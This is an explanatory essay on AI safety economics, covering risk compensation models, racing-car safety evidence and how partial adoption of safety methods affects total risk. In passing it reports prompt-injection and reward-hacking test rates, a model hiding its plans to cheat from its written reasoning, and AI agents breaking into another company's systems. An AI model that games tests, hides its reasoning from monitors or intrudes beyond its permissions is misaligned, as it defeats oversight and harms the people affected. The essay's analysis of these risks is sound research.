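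Many good practices have not spread. Almost no company lets an independent expert review its safety evaluations properly, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. Cost easily explains the lack of uplift trials, which need many participants and take time. But only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy, although publishing one costs almost nothing. The other seven may be more worried about what employees would reveal than about the cost.

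Developers differ partly because of their customers, who can be harmed by "prompt injection", where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. In Gray Swan's tests, as reported by iAfrica, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models did almost as well, but attackers succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia.

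The same tests show that results vary widely among developers under commercial pressure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of the tests for reward hacking, or getting a good score without properly doing the task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did so in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Open-weight models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Nvidia also had among the highest rates. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Google because Flash is cheaper than the flagship models, though customers dislike cheating in cheaper models too.

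Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start its own race to the top. Public scores could make it easier for customers to choose safer models, especially businesses that want to run open-weight models themselves. The scores could also encourage companies to train their models for the tests. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 new safety benchmarks, and the work might help Nvidia improve its models or just learn what the testers look for.

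Money may also matter, since the three developers with the best grades are also the three that lead in capability. Redwood Research's account predicts this pattern, because a stronger company can afford to spend more on safety. But xAI has far more computing power than Z.ai and got a lower overall grade, so money alone does not guarantee a better grade. Leading companies also attract the most attention from journalists, governments and their own staff, which would produce the same pattern even if they cared no more about safety than the others.

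Staff pressure is the hardest explanation to test, because an employee who persuades a manager to fix a dangerous training process usually leaves no public record. The clearest evidence is indirect. Companies compete for researchers who care about safety, and Amodei's account of the race to the top depends partly on those researchers preferring responsible employers. Such pressure would affect Anthropic and OpenAI much more than a company that recruits few of these researchers.

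Law and public promises seem to explain the most about safety frameworks, although nine companies are too few to be sure. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, run an emergency drill and arranged round-the-clock contact with government agencies. But it had no published framework, and it kept its plan for controlling AGI private because the field was changing too fast. The reviewers thought its grades owed more to Chinese regulation than to its own initiative. If they are right, a Chinese government rule would do more to spread a safety method among Chinese developers than another good example set by a San Francisco company.

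## Can a better safety method leave risk where it was?

Even if every frontier developer, in China as well as the United States, properly implements a published safety method, total risk could end up where it started because of risk compensation. The developers may build more powerful models, release them sooner or sell them to more people, offsetting some or all of the method's reduction in risk.

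### The safety-performance trade-off

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) offers a tool for exploring how this could happen among competing companies. Its central curve shows how safe a system can be at each level of performance. A company can build a more capable system if it accepts a greater chance of disaster.

A safety breakthrough raises the curve relating safety to performance, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. Because this applies to stronger systems too, a company that had avoided them as too dangerous may now think they are worth building. Building one moves the company along the new curve towards higher performance and lower safety. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competition can push companies so far along the curve that the safety benefit disappears.

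Suppose each point of performance lowers the chance that a system is safe by 5 percentage points, and two rival companies have both built systems with a performance of 4. Each system then has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A safety breakthrough halves the reduction to 2.5 percentage points per point of performance, which raises that chance to 90 per cent if the companies change nothing else. But either company could now get ahead by building a more powerful system, and the other would feel pressure to follow. If both go to a performance of 8, the chance falls back to 80 per cent and neither company has gained on the other. Their customers have better products, but the breakthrough has not reduced the risk.

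Risk compensation can happen without competition, but a rival makes it stronger because a more powerful model then improves the developer's chance of beating the rival, on top of whatever the model itself is worth. The developer also bears only part of the harm from a disaster. In the more decisive races that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a developer would have even more reason to turn a safety gain into performance. Modeling Cooperation adds that a lack of regulation makes new technologies more prone to risk compensation.

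### A calculation with two companies

The offset need not be complete. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related model in which each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Their formulas are:

performance: *p* = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety: *s* = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ *p*^θ

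Here *s* is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 10 means odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91 per cent. *A* measures how productive safety research is. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises, and Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. In the main version of their model, any company can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race.

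A safety breakthrough is an increase in *A*. The table uses these formulas to show what happens to two identical companies when *A* doubles from 10 to 20. It assumes that α and β are 0.5, that θ, *B* and the price of computing are 1, and that each company would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning.

| | Before | After, if nobody responds | After both respond |
|---|---|---|---|
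| Each company's spending on safety | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Each company's spending on performance | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Chance of a disaster | 17% | 9% | 12% |

The companies' response cancels nearly 40 per cent of the improvement. They spend 40 per cent more on performance, which makes their systems harder to keep safe. They also spend a quarter less on safety, which economists call crowding out, because the breakthrough lets them get more from each unit of spending. The two changes contribute roughly equally to the loss.

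The result depends on the values used, and nobody knows the right ones. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves with computing much as performance does, but note that there is far less research on safety.

Crowding out can also occur between companies at different stages of production. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, perhaps because the first company leaves more of the work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both companies can make the product safer and improve its performance compared with no regulation.

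### When companies cannot go any faster

Safety improvements reduce risk much more reliably at the performance boundary, the level of performance beyond which further gains cost too much to pursue. Suppose the two companies in the earlier example cannot get past a performance of 10. After the first breakthrough they are at 8 and their systems are 80 per cent safe. A further breakthrough halves the safety lost per unit of performance again, to 1.25 percentage points. The companies would have to reach 16 to return to the old level of risk, but they can only reach 10, so their systems become 87.5 per cent safe. If the loss per unit halves once more, their systems become about 94 per cent safe.

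Small improvements may therefore achieve nothing until they add up to a large one. Modeling Cooperation concludes from this that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. A reckless company is already building the most powerful system it can, so a safety method can't make it more reckless. But a moderately careful company has been limiting the power of its system, and may stop doing so once it has a safety method.

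But the boundary can move, because developers keep getting more chips and better algorithms, and a safety method may itself help them build stronger systems, as human feedback did. Modeling Cooperation says the model leaves this out, and expects a moving boundary to cause some risk compensation, though less than when companies are far from the boundary.

### Can a safety method increase total risk?

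In some versions of the trade-off model, a breakthrough makes the world more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice because it requires the restrictive assumptions that the improvement works at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines who wins the race.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) gives the possibility more weight, although all three also helped build the trade-off model. It concludes that in a race between states, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making the riskiest technologies safer if competitors are not using them.

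An example with one developer shows how such a reversal could happen. The developer must choose between a cautious system and a bold one. The cautious system is worth 6 if it works and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The bold one is worth 8 if it works and has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0. The developer chooses the cautious system because its expected value is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, compared with 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 for the bold one.

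Now a safety method cuts the bold system's risk from 30 to 20 per cent. The bold system's expected value becomes 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the developer builds it, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The method would have to cut the bold system's risk below 5 per cent to make the world safer than it was at the start. But if the method worked only on the cautious system and cut its risk to 2 per cent, the developer would stay with that system and the chance of disaster would fall from 5 to 2 per cent. Modeling Cooperation likewise includes safety insights that do not scale with performance in its list of ways to reduce risk.

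The assumption that an improvement works at every level may be less restrictive than it sounds, because safety researchers worry that today's methods will fail on stronger models and are looking for ones that won't. If they succeed, they also give developers more reason to build the stronger models, so the methods researchers most want could also produce the largest offset. That is a poor reason to abandon the search, since developers may build those models anyway.

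### A developer with no rivals

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) leaves out competition, which complicates these models, and shows the basic logic with a single AI laboratory. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work, *S*. The lab then chooses *C*, which represents both how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe. The chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), which falls as *C* increases and rises as *S* increases.

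If everyone survives, the lab's benefit is *C* + *k*. The number *k* is the value that the lab places on life without AI, compared with a catastrophe, which counts as 0. The lab chooses *C* to make its expected benefit as large as possible:

expected benefit = exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in *C* raises the benefit of survival by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/*S* per unit. The lab raises *C* until these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no greater than *k*, AI is too dangerous to be worth building, so the lab sets *C* at 0 and everyone survives.

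Suppose *k* = 0, meaning the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. It then chooses *C* = *S*. The chance of survival is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, however much safety work anyone does, because if safety work doubles, the lab doubles capability too.

Trammell thinks a lab would more typically prefer life without AI to a catastrophe. The next table takes *k* = 1 and also shows what happens if the lab cannot raise *C* above 3, this model's version of a performance boundary.

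| Safety work, *S* | *C* without a limit | Survival | *C* with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

Without a limit, safety work makes survival less likely at every step after the first. If there is a limit, the chance of survival falls until the lab reaches it and then rises. Even after 16 units of safety work, survival is still less likely than at the start, because the lab was not building AI at all then.

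Aviation followed a similar path. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements made flying so much more common that the number of crashes rose. After that, there was little to gain from flying more recklessly, so further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight.

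Accepting more risk makes sense for the lab. With *k* = 1, its expected benefit rises from 1 to 1.21 when safety work goes from 1 to 2, and to 1.89 when safety work reaches 4. But somebody who gets the same benefit from AI and values life without it at 10 would refuse that risk, because the same changes reduce their expected benefit from 10 to 6.7 and then to 6.1.

A commenter on the post doubted that researchers at AI companies want different things from safety researchers outside, and thought the two groups mostly disagree about how large the danger is. Trammell agreed that this disagreement could matter more than a difference in values, but noted that the logic of compensation mostly still applies if the two sides disagree only about the overall size of the risk.

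The percentages in the table depend heavily on the formula for survival, so they are not forecasts. With *k* = 0 and a survival chance of 1 − *C*²/*S*, for example, the lab would always choose a 67 per cent chance of survival instead of 37 per cent, and safety work would still make no difference to that chance. The lesson is the direction of the effect, which holds only if the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe and fear of a catastrophe keeps it well below the capability it would otherwise choose.

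### What happened when cars became safer

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from driving. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied American rules that required safer cars. He concluded that drivers largely cancelled the benefit by driving more dangerously. Economists now often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect.

People still disagree about what Peltzman showed. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes the offset in his study as partial, whereas Trammell says drivers largely compensated. A writer in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, objects to accounts in which compensation makes a safety rule less beneficial than expected, arguing that faster driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. A more capable AI model is also a benefit, but it could endanger the whole world, whereas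 a speeding driver endangers far fewer people.

Peltzman's data covered all kinds of drivers and roads, so many other things could have affected the number of deaths. Economists so turned to NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Russell Sobel said that racing let his team compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

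Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) analysed NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and there were more accidents. But Jayski's *Study* (2007) reports that total injuries fell, because the better protection outweighed the extra recklessness.

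Andrew Maness estimated the size of the effect in a later study. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, he examined 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10 per cent improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8 per cent. If this means that each crash is 10 per cent less likely to injure the driver but there are 3.8 per cent more crashes, injuries fall by 6.6 per cent instead of 10, and about a third of the benefit is lost.

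Two other racing studies are less reassuring. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a complete offset of their benefit. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. A rule can therefore protect the person who takes the risk while increasing the danger to people nearby.

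The evidence from ordinary roads is mixed. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. However, the study may have been unable to detect a modest benefit. Cohen and Einav's 2003 study of American seat-belt laws found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless.

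Trammell acknowledges that many studies find little or no compensation, but thinks it would be wrong to conclude that the effect is not real. Drivers would obviously take more care if steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. Drivers may also take years to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits, so a study of only the period just after a new rule could miss the response.

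The difference between racing and ordinary driving may come from how much drivers can gain by taking more risk. A commuter who drives recklessly might save a few minutes, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster might win. AI developers are more like racing drivers in this respect. But racing drivers see crashes all the time and can learn how dangerous their cars are, whereas nobody has seen the kind of AI catastrophe that developers are supposed to be weighing.

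In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants became more reckless only at the lowest of the three levels of risk. People might therefore ignore a modest change in danger but respond to a very large one. Small safety improvements would then keep their full benefit, while added recklessness would offset some of the benefit of large ones, the reverse of what the trade-off model predicts. The experiment was small, though, and participants may have focused more on their rival than on the odds.

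### What would count as evidence among AI developers?

As of 2024, Trammell knew of no estimate of risk compensation in AI. Risk compensation is hard to measure because nobody can see what a developer would have done without a safety method. A company's statement that a new safeguard allows it to release a model is some evidence of risk compensation, but the company might have released the model anyway.

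Training models on human feedback may be an early case. Trammell suggests that by making AI more reliable, it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This effect on labs' willingness to release models is separate from any capability spillover, which would affect what they are able to build.

The biological safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google introduced in 2025 are a clearer case, because the companies' own safety frameworks called for them. If the companies would have followed their frameworks and kept the models internal without the safeguards, then the safeguards made the releases possible. But the companies might have changed the frameworks and released the models anyway, in which case the safeguards made those releases safer. That is a real possibility, since leading developers have since weakened other promises.

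Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but only Fable, which has strong safeguards, is open to everyone. This close link between safeguards and wider access is what risk compensation would look like. But the effect on risk still depends on what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards.

Whether a misuse filter lowers risk depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a model would attract one serious attempt at misuse a year if access were restricted, and 500 if anyone could use it. A filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, so five succeed each year after a public release. If the company would otherwise have kept the model restricted, the filter has led to five successful attempts instead of one. If it would otherwise have released the model to everyone without a filter, the filter has reduced successful attempts from 500 to five.

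Outsiders could learn more from internal documents, which might show that a company delayed a release until a safeguard was ready. Companies could also write down, before they test a new safeguard, what they will do if it fails. Outsiders might learn the most when someone discovers a serious flaw in a safeguard after release. A company that then restricted access would show that it had been relying on the safeguard, while one that left access unchanged would probably have released the model without the safeguard.

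Safety frameworks may build some risk compensation into company policy. If a framework sets an acceptable level of risk, a method that lowers risk allows the company to build and release stronger models until it reaches that level again. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that whole populations behave this way. *Alignment Backfire* describes his theory, risk homeostasis, as the idea that people keep to a target level of risk and become less careful when safety devices take them below it. A company with such a target would use every safety method to build more capable models. But it would also become more careful when its models became more dangerous, so having a target could still be much better than having none.

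### Are developers holding anything back?

Risk compensation can happen only if developers have been holding back because of the danger. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* called this "meaningful restraint" and did not think there was much of it. If developers are already going as fast as they can, a safety method cannot make them go faster, so its full benefit remains.

Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, but thought there was a good chance this would change. When AI was neither very capable nor very dangerous, developers had little to fear from building more of it. If they could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with a large risk of catastrophe, fear would hold them back more, and a safety method would then remove more restraint. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos suggest that this had begun to happen for some uses by late 2026. For many other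 products, a shortage of chips or engineers probably limits developers more than fear does.

The effect of a better method also depends on why a developer shows restraint. Redwood Research considers trade-off models useful for reasonable developers but poor for pressured ones. A pressured company might not respond to a better method at all, since it was never calculating the risk, but it could still respond to a change in the pressure. For example, if the method reassured the company's critics, they might stop objecting to a more dangerous model.

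*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises another model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. A method that lowered the risk could then remove one reason not to race. However, faster progress on safety can also favour pacing, because firms that wait for it lose less time.

### Safety work that reveals danger

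A lot of safety research measures how dangerous a system is without making it safer, though the results can make a developer more careful. Trammell distinguishes this work from safety work in the model's sense, and suggests that if decision-makers underestimate a risk, researchers could use evaluations of AI systems to correct them.

The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back gave another argument for this kind of research. When developers disagree about the danger, the least worried one is the most likely to go ahead. Research that gives them all a similar picture of the risk could therefore prevent the worst decision, even if it did not change the average developer's opinion. The commenter argued that much technical safety work does this, because it also shows how much risk remains after a developer has taken each precaution.

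Evaluations can also encourage developers to take risks. OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become, and the reassuring result made the release easier to justify, though a worrying one could have stopped it. If the tests are accurate, evaluations should work this way, because they let developers go ahead with the safer systems and hold back the more dangerous ones.

### When the offset takes time

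Even a complete offset takes time. A developer can add a filter within weeks to a model it already sells, but it may need a year to train the more powerful model that the filter would make acceptable. During that year, the risk is lower. Trammell gives this delay as one reason compensation is usually only partial, and recommends safety work in areas where the delay is long.

The delay would be more valuable if people used the time to prepare, for example by passing laws or improving their defences against cyberattacks. But the delay also makes compensation easy to miss, because a company that hasn't changed its plans a month after a paper comes out may still change them later.

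A safety improvement can also be too large to offset. If a method removed almost all the danger from the most powerful systems developers could build, they could not restore the old level of risk. No known alignment method comes close to this. Several modest methods together might, but developers could offset each one before the next arrived, so risk might not fall until the last few were in place.

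### Safer from accidents, easier to misuse

An alignment method can also replace one danger with another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe on its own, while aligned AGI could help people cause one on purpose. They think many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. InstructGPT was a small example, since it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

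A better alignment method can leave total risk almost unchanged even if no developer becomes more reckless. For example, it might lower the chance of a catastrophe through misalignment from 3 to 1 per cent but raise the chance of one through misuse from 1 to 3 per cent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that, in principle, researchers could develop alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse. They also recommend making safeguards harder to break, using AI control and, especially, governing AI well. A developer could combine an alignment method with filters against misuse, as the leading closed-weight companies do, but this would not work for open-weight models.

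### False confidence

The lab in Trammell's model knows how much danger it is accepting. The result can be much worse when a developer overestimates a safety method and so accepts more danger than it realizes. Trammell finds that when a lab misjudges how safe its system is, the error can increase compensation, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

The next table applies the model's formulas to the earlier example with *k* = 1. The lab starts with two units of safety work, and a new method is expected to raise this to four.

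| Does the method work? | Does the lab think it works? | Capability chosen | Real chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method yet | | 1 | 61% |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 47% |
| No | Yes | 3 | 22% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 78% |

If the lab trusts a method that fails, it chooses the same capability as if the method had worked. It believes the chance of survival is 47 per cent, but the real figure is 22 per cent. If the lab doubts a method that works, it stays cautious and gets the full benefit, though in practice it might not use the method at all. Trammell likewise notes that a safety insight probably has no effect unless the lab knows about it and implements it.

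False confidence is also worse than ordinary compensation because the developer gets a result it would have rejected had it known the truth. Under ordinary compensation, outsiders may object, but the developer is choosing what it wants, so better information would not change its mind. False confidence should be easier to fix, because a developer that has misjudged a method would benefit from better information.

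A method is most likely to create false confidence if it removes the signs of a problem but not the problem itself. For example, when the OpenAI model learned to hide its plans to cheat, anyone who checked only its written reasoning would have thought the training had worked. *Alignment Backfire* proposes that alignment methods may more generally move risk from harmful answers that tests can detect to places where developers rarely look, such as other languages or the behaviour of groups of AI systems. This is a hypothesis from a preprint, and it is too early to assume that it holds for every alignment method.

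A method may also work well for years and then fail on a stronger model. Success in ordinary use would encourage the developer to rely on the method more, and they might discover the failure only after giving a model access to something important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence about the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that several leading companies have voluntarily adopted.

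Another commenter on Trammell's post suggested comparing how much a method reduces risk with how much people think it does. If people think the reduction is much larger than it is, correcting them could do more good than improving the method. Researchers could help by reporting which models and attacks defeated a method and which did not, and by letting people with no stake in the method try to break it before a developer uses it to justify a release.

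## How far does total risk fall when only some developers adopt?

A method that only some developers use can still lower total risk, and a short calculation shows by roughly how much. Suppose the developers' risks are independent, so that a catastrophe at one company makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely. The world then avoids disaster only if every developer does, and the chance of that is the product of their separate chances:

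total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the first developer causes a catastrophe, *p*₂ is the second developer's chance, and so on up to the last of the *n* developers.

In an illustrative group of five developers, three are careful and carry a risk of 1 per cent each, and the other two carry 8 per cent each. A new alignment method removes three quarters of the risk from any developer that adopts it.

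| Who adopts the method | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 17.9% |
| The three careful developers | 16.0% |
| The two less careful developers | 6.8% |
| All five | 4.7% |
| The three careful developers, while the other two rise to 9% each | 17.8% |

When the three careful developers adopt the method, most of the field is using it, but total risk falls by only about a tenth because these developers contributed little risk to begin with. Even if the method made them perfectly safe, total risk would still be 15.4 per cent.

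The less careful pair could lower total risk more, even if they implemented the method poorly. If it removed only a quarter of their risk, total risk would fall to 14.3 per cent. An inventor might therefore reduce risk more by persuading one less careful developer to use the method, even badly, than by helping a careful one to perfect it.

The last row of the table shows what happens if adoption by the careful developers affects the others, who might, for example, see a chance to take the lead and cut their own precautions. A one-percentage-point rise in risk at each of these two companies cancels nearly all of the benefit, and any rise much above that makes total risk higher than it was before anyone adopted the method.

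Real developers' risks are probably not independent, because the companies use similar techniques and hire one another's staff. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw could cause every failure, and total risk would then equal the highest individual risk, 8 per cent. It would stay at 8 per cent if only the three careful developers adopted the method, but fall to 2 per cent if the other two did.

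### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask how well this idea fits AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The answer depends on how different people's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules:

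- **Sum.** Everyone's contributions add up, as when countries cut their carbon emissions.
- **Weakest link.** The smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. If each landowner on a low island maintains a stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.
- **Best shot.** Only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, one success may be enough.

Hirshleifer found that people tend to provide too little of a public good under the sum rule. The shortfall tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule, where a landowner who neglects the sea wall floods his own house, and larger under the best-shot rule, where a laboratory can leave the vaccine to another. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the theory.

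The comparison with an island's flood wall is less encouraging for AI safety than it sounds, for two reasons. First, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch of wall, so the landowner who cares least about floods sets the level for the whole island. In AI, that would be the developer who thinks the danger is smallest. Second, a developer that cuts safety may win the race, whereas a landowner gains nothing by having the lowest wall.

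Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's authority, follows the sum rule fairly closely if the developers' risks are independent, so removing one percentage point of risk from any developer lowers the total by about the same amount. The two less careful developers in the example matter more only because they have a combined 16 points to remove, compared with a combined three for the three careful developers. The more the developers' flaws overlap, the closer loss of control comes to following the weakest-link rule.

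Misuse is closer to the weakest-link rule from the start, because attackers can choose which model to use. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses contests in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers as strong as their best. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to misuse AI, spread evenly over five models, and four of the developers install a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts. About 208 attempts would succeed if the attackers stayed where they were. If they all moved to the unfiltered model, all 1,000 would succeed, as many as before anyone installed a filter.

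However, a weak model with no safeguards may be no use to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The developers that matter most are therefore those with both powerful models and poor safeguards.

Defence against other people's AI is partly a best-shot good, meaning that the level of protection depends on the most capable defender. Once one company finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's makers can release a fix for everyone. But each hospital, bank and power station still has to install it, and an attacker can exploit the flaw at any that hasn't.

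### Could safety research hand the lead to reckless developers?

An online essay from 2026, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that something like the last row of the table could happen to the whole field. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The essay has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
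2. Careful developers progress more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful developers will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers propose.

If researchers keep showing that AI needs more safeguards and no government enforces them, careful developers adopt the safeguards and slow down while reckless developers continue at full speed. Once the reckless developers are ahead, investors and self-improving AI widen the gap until the careful developers hardly matter. With less safety research, the careful developers would be only slightly slower, and a lucky breakthrough could still put them in front. With strong research and strong regulation, everyone would have to slow down together. The essay therefore recommends spending more on policy, preferably without cutting research.

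The claim about uneven adoption seems to have the best support, because companies' safety frameworks differ. *Have we already lost*, a post from April 2026, says that many of the frameworks that followed Anthropic's were much less strict, and that many don't mention withdrawing a model at all. But the claim applies only to safeguards that have a downside for the developer. Both careful and careless companies adopted training on human feedback because it made chatbots better.

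A reckless developer is more dangerous than a careful one with an equally powerful model. But models often differ in power, and a careful company with the most powerful model may be able to do more harm than a reckless one with a weak model. OpenAI has better safety grades than most of its rivals, yet its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. This helps explain the essay's concern about who leads, since a reckless company becomes much more dangerous when it also has the best model.

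The evidence that leads grow by themselves is mixed. The top score on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI had the top score at the end of 2024, Google took it on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. A lead that grew by itself would not change hands so easily. Followers can copy what leaders do, which seems to have offset any advantage so far. That could change if AI systems take over most of the work of building their successors, because the company with the best model would then also have the best AI researchers.

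### Do safeguards cost enough speed to change the ranking?

The essay gives several reasons to believe that careful developers are slower, though it calls this perhaps its weakest claim. Safety testing uses computing power, and a failed test can force a company to retrain a model. Investors may prefer companies that spend money on capabilities rather than safety. A careful company may also turn down profitable work, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the US Department of Defense. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and federal contractors could not use its products.

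Yet the three companies with the best safety grades also lead in capability, contrary to the argument's prediction. They might be further ahead without their safeguards, but the safeguards have evidently not caused them to fall behind.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of how large the setback would have to be. In late May 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored 159.4 points, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, Anthropic was less than three months behind OpenAI and about four months ahead of Moonshot. These estimates are loose because each score's uncertainty range is about 11 points wide.

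A safeguard that delayed every release by three months could therefore change the order of the leading companies, and a four-month delay could bring Anthropic level with Moonshot. Such a delay would set a company back only once, but slower progress would set it back further every year. A company that progressed 10 per cent more slowly than its rivals would lose about five weeks a year, while one that progressed 1 per cent more slowly would lose less than four days.

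Many safeguards slow a developer much less than that. Anthropic's newest filter adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run its models, and running models for customers is separate from developing new ones. The precautions that slow a company most are probably those that restrict its own use of its models. The essay describes careful laboratories testing a model at length before letting it make decisions about the design of new AI, while reckless ones start using it at once. If internal models really do double the pace of progress, as METR found at Anthropic, keeping each new model from its own researchers for several months would slow a company far more than any filter does.

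The essay also assumes that safety research mainly adds to the list of things a careful developer must do. Some research shortens the list or makes it cheaper to follow. Anthropic's cheaper filter, for example, helps only companies that were already paying for one. Such research should help careful developers keep the lead. The essay concedes that its argument would be weaker if research reduced the computing needed for safety testing, though it adds that investors might avoid careful companies anyway.

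Customers might also reward careful developers, for example because a business does not want its data to leak. According to the essay, these concerns may have little to do with catastrophic risk, but the money these customers spend still helps a careful company buy chips.

On balance, the argument does not show that safety research has made the world more dangerous so far. It works better as a warning about future safeguards that would hold developers back, especially limits on using AI to build AI. If only careful companies accept those limits, that could decide who wins the race.

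### Can a careful leader protect everyone else?

The table at the start of this section leaves out what careful developers might do with their safe systems. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, compared AI development to a race through a minefield. Every racer wants to be in front, but one who moves too fast can set off a mine that endangers everyone. A careful developer has to move slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster, but fast enough that less careful developers' systems cannot overpower its own.

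Karnofsky argued that if careful developers stop building powerful AI altogether, the incautious ones will probably end up with the most powerful systems. He hoped that careful developers could together "contain" the others by stopping them from deploying dangerous AI or by preventing that AI from causing a catastrophe. An alignment method would then protect people well beyond its adopters' own customers, because the adopters could trust their systems to help with containment.

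A careful leading developer could use its AI to find security holes before anyone else's AI exploits them. This already seems to be happening. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in software vulnerability disclosures after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and signs that AI is finding them in large numbers. But disclosing a flaw doesn't repair it, so the spike is better evidence that AI can find flaws than that software has become safer.

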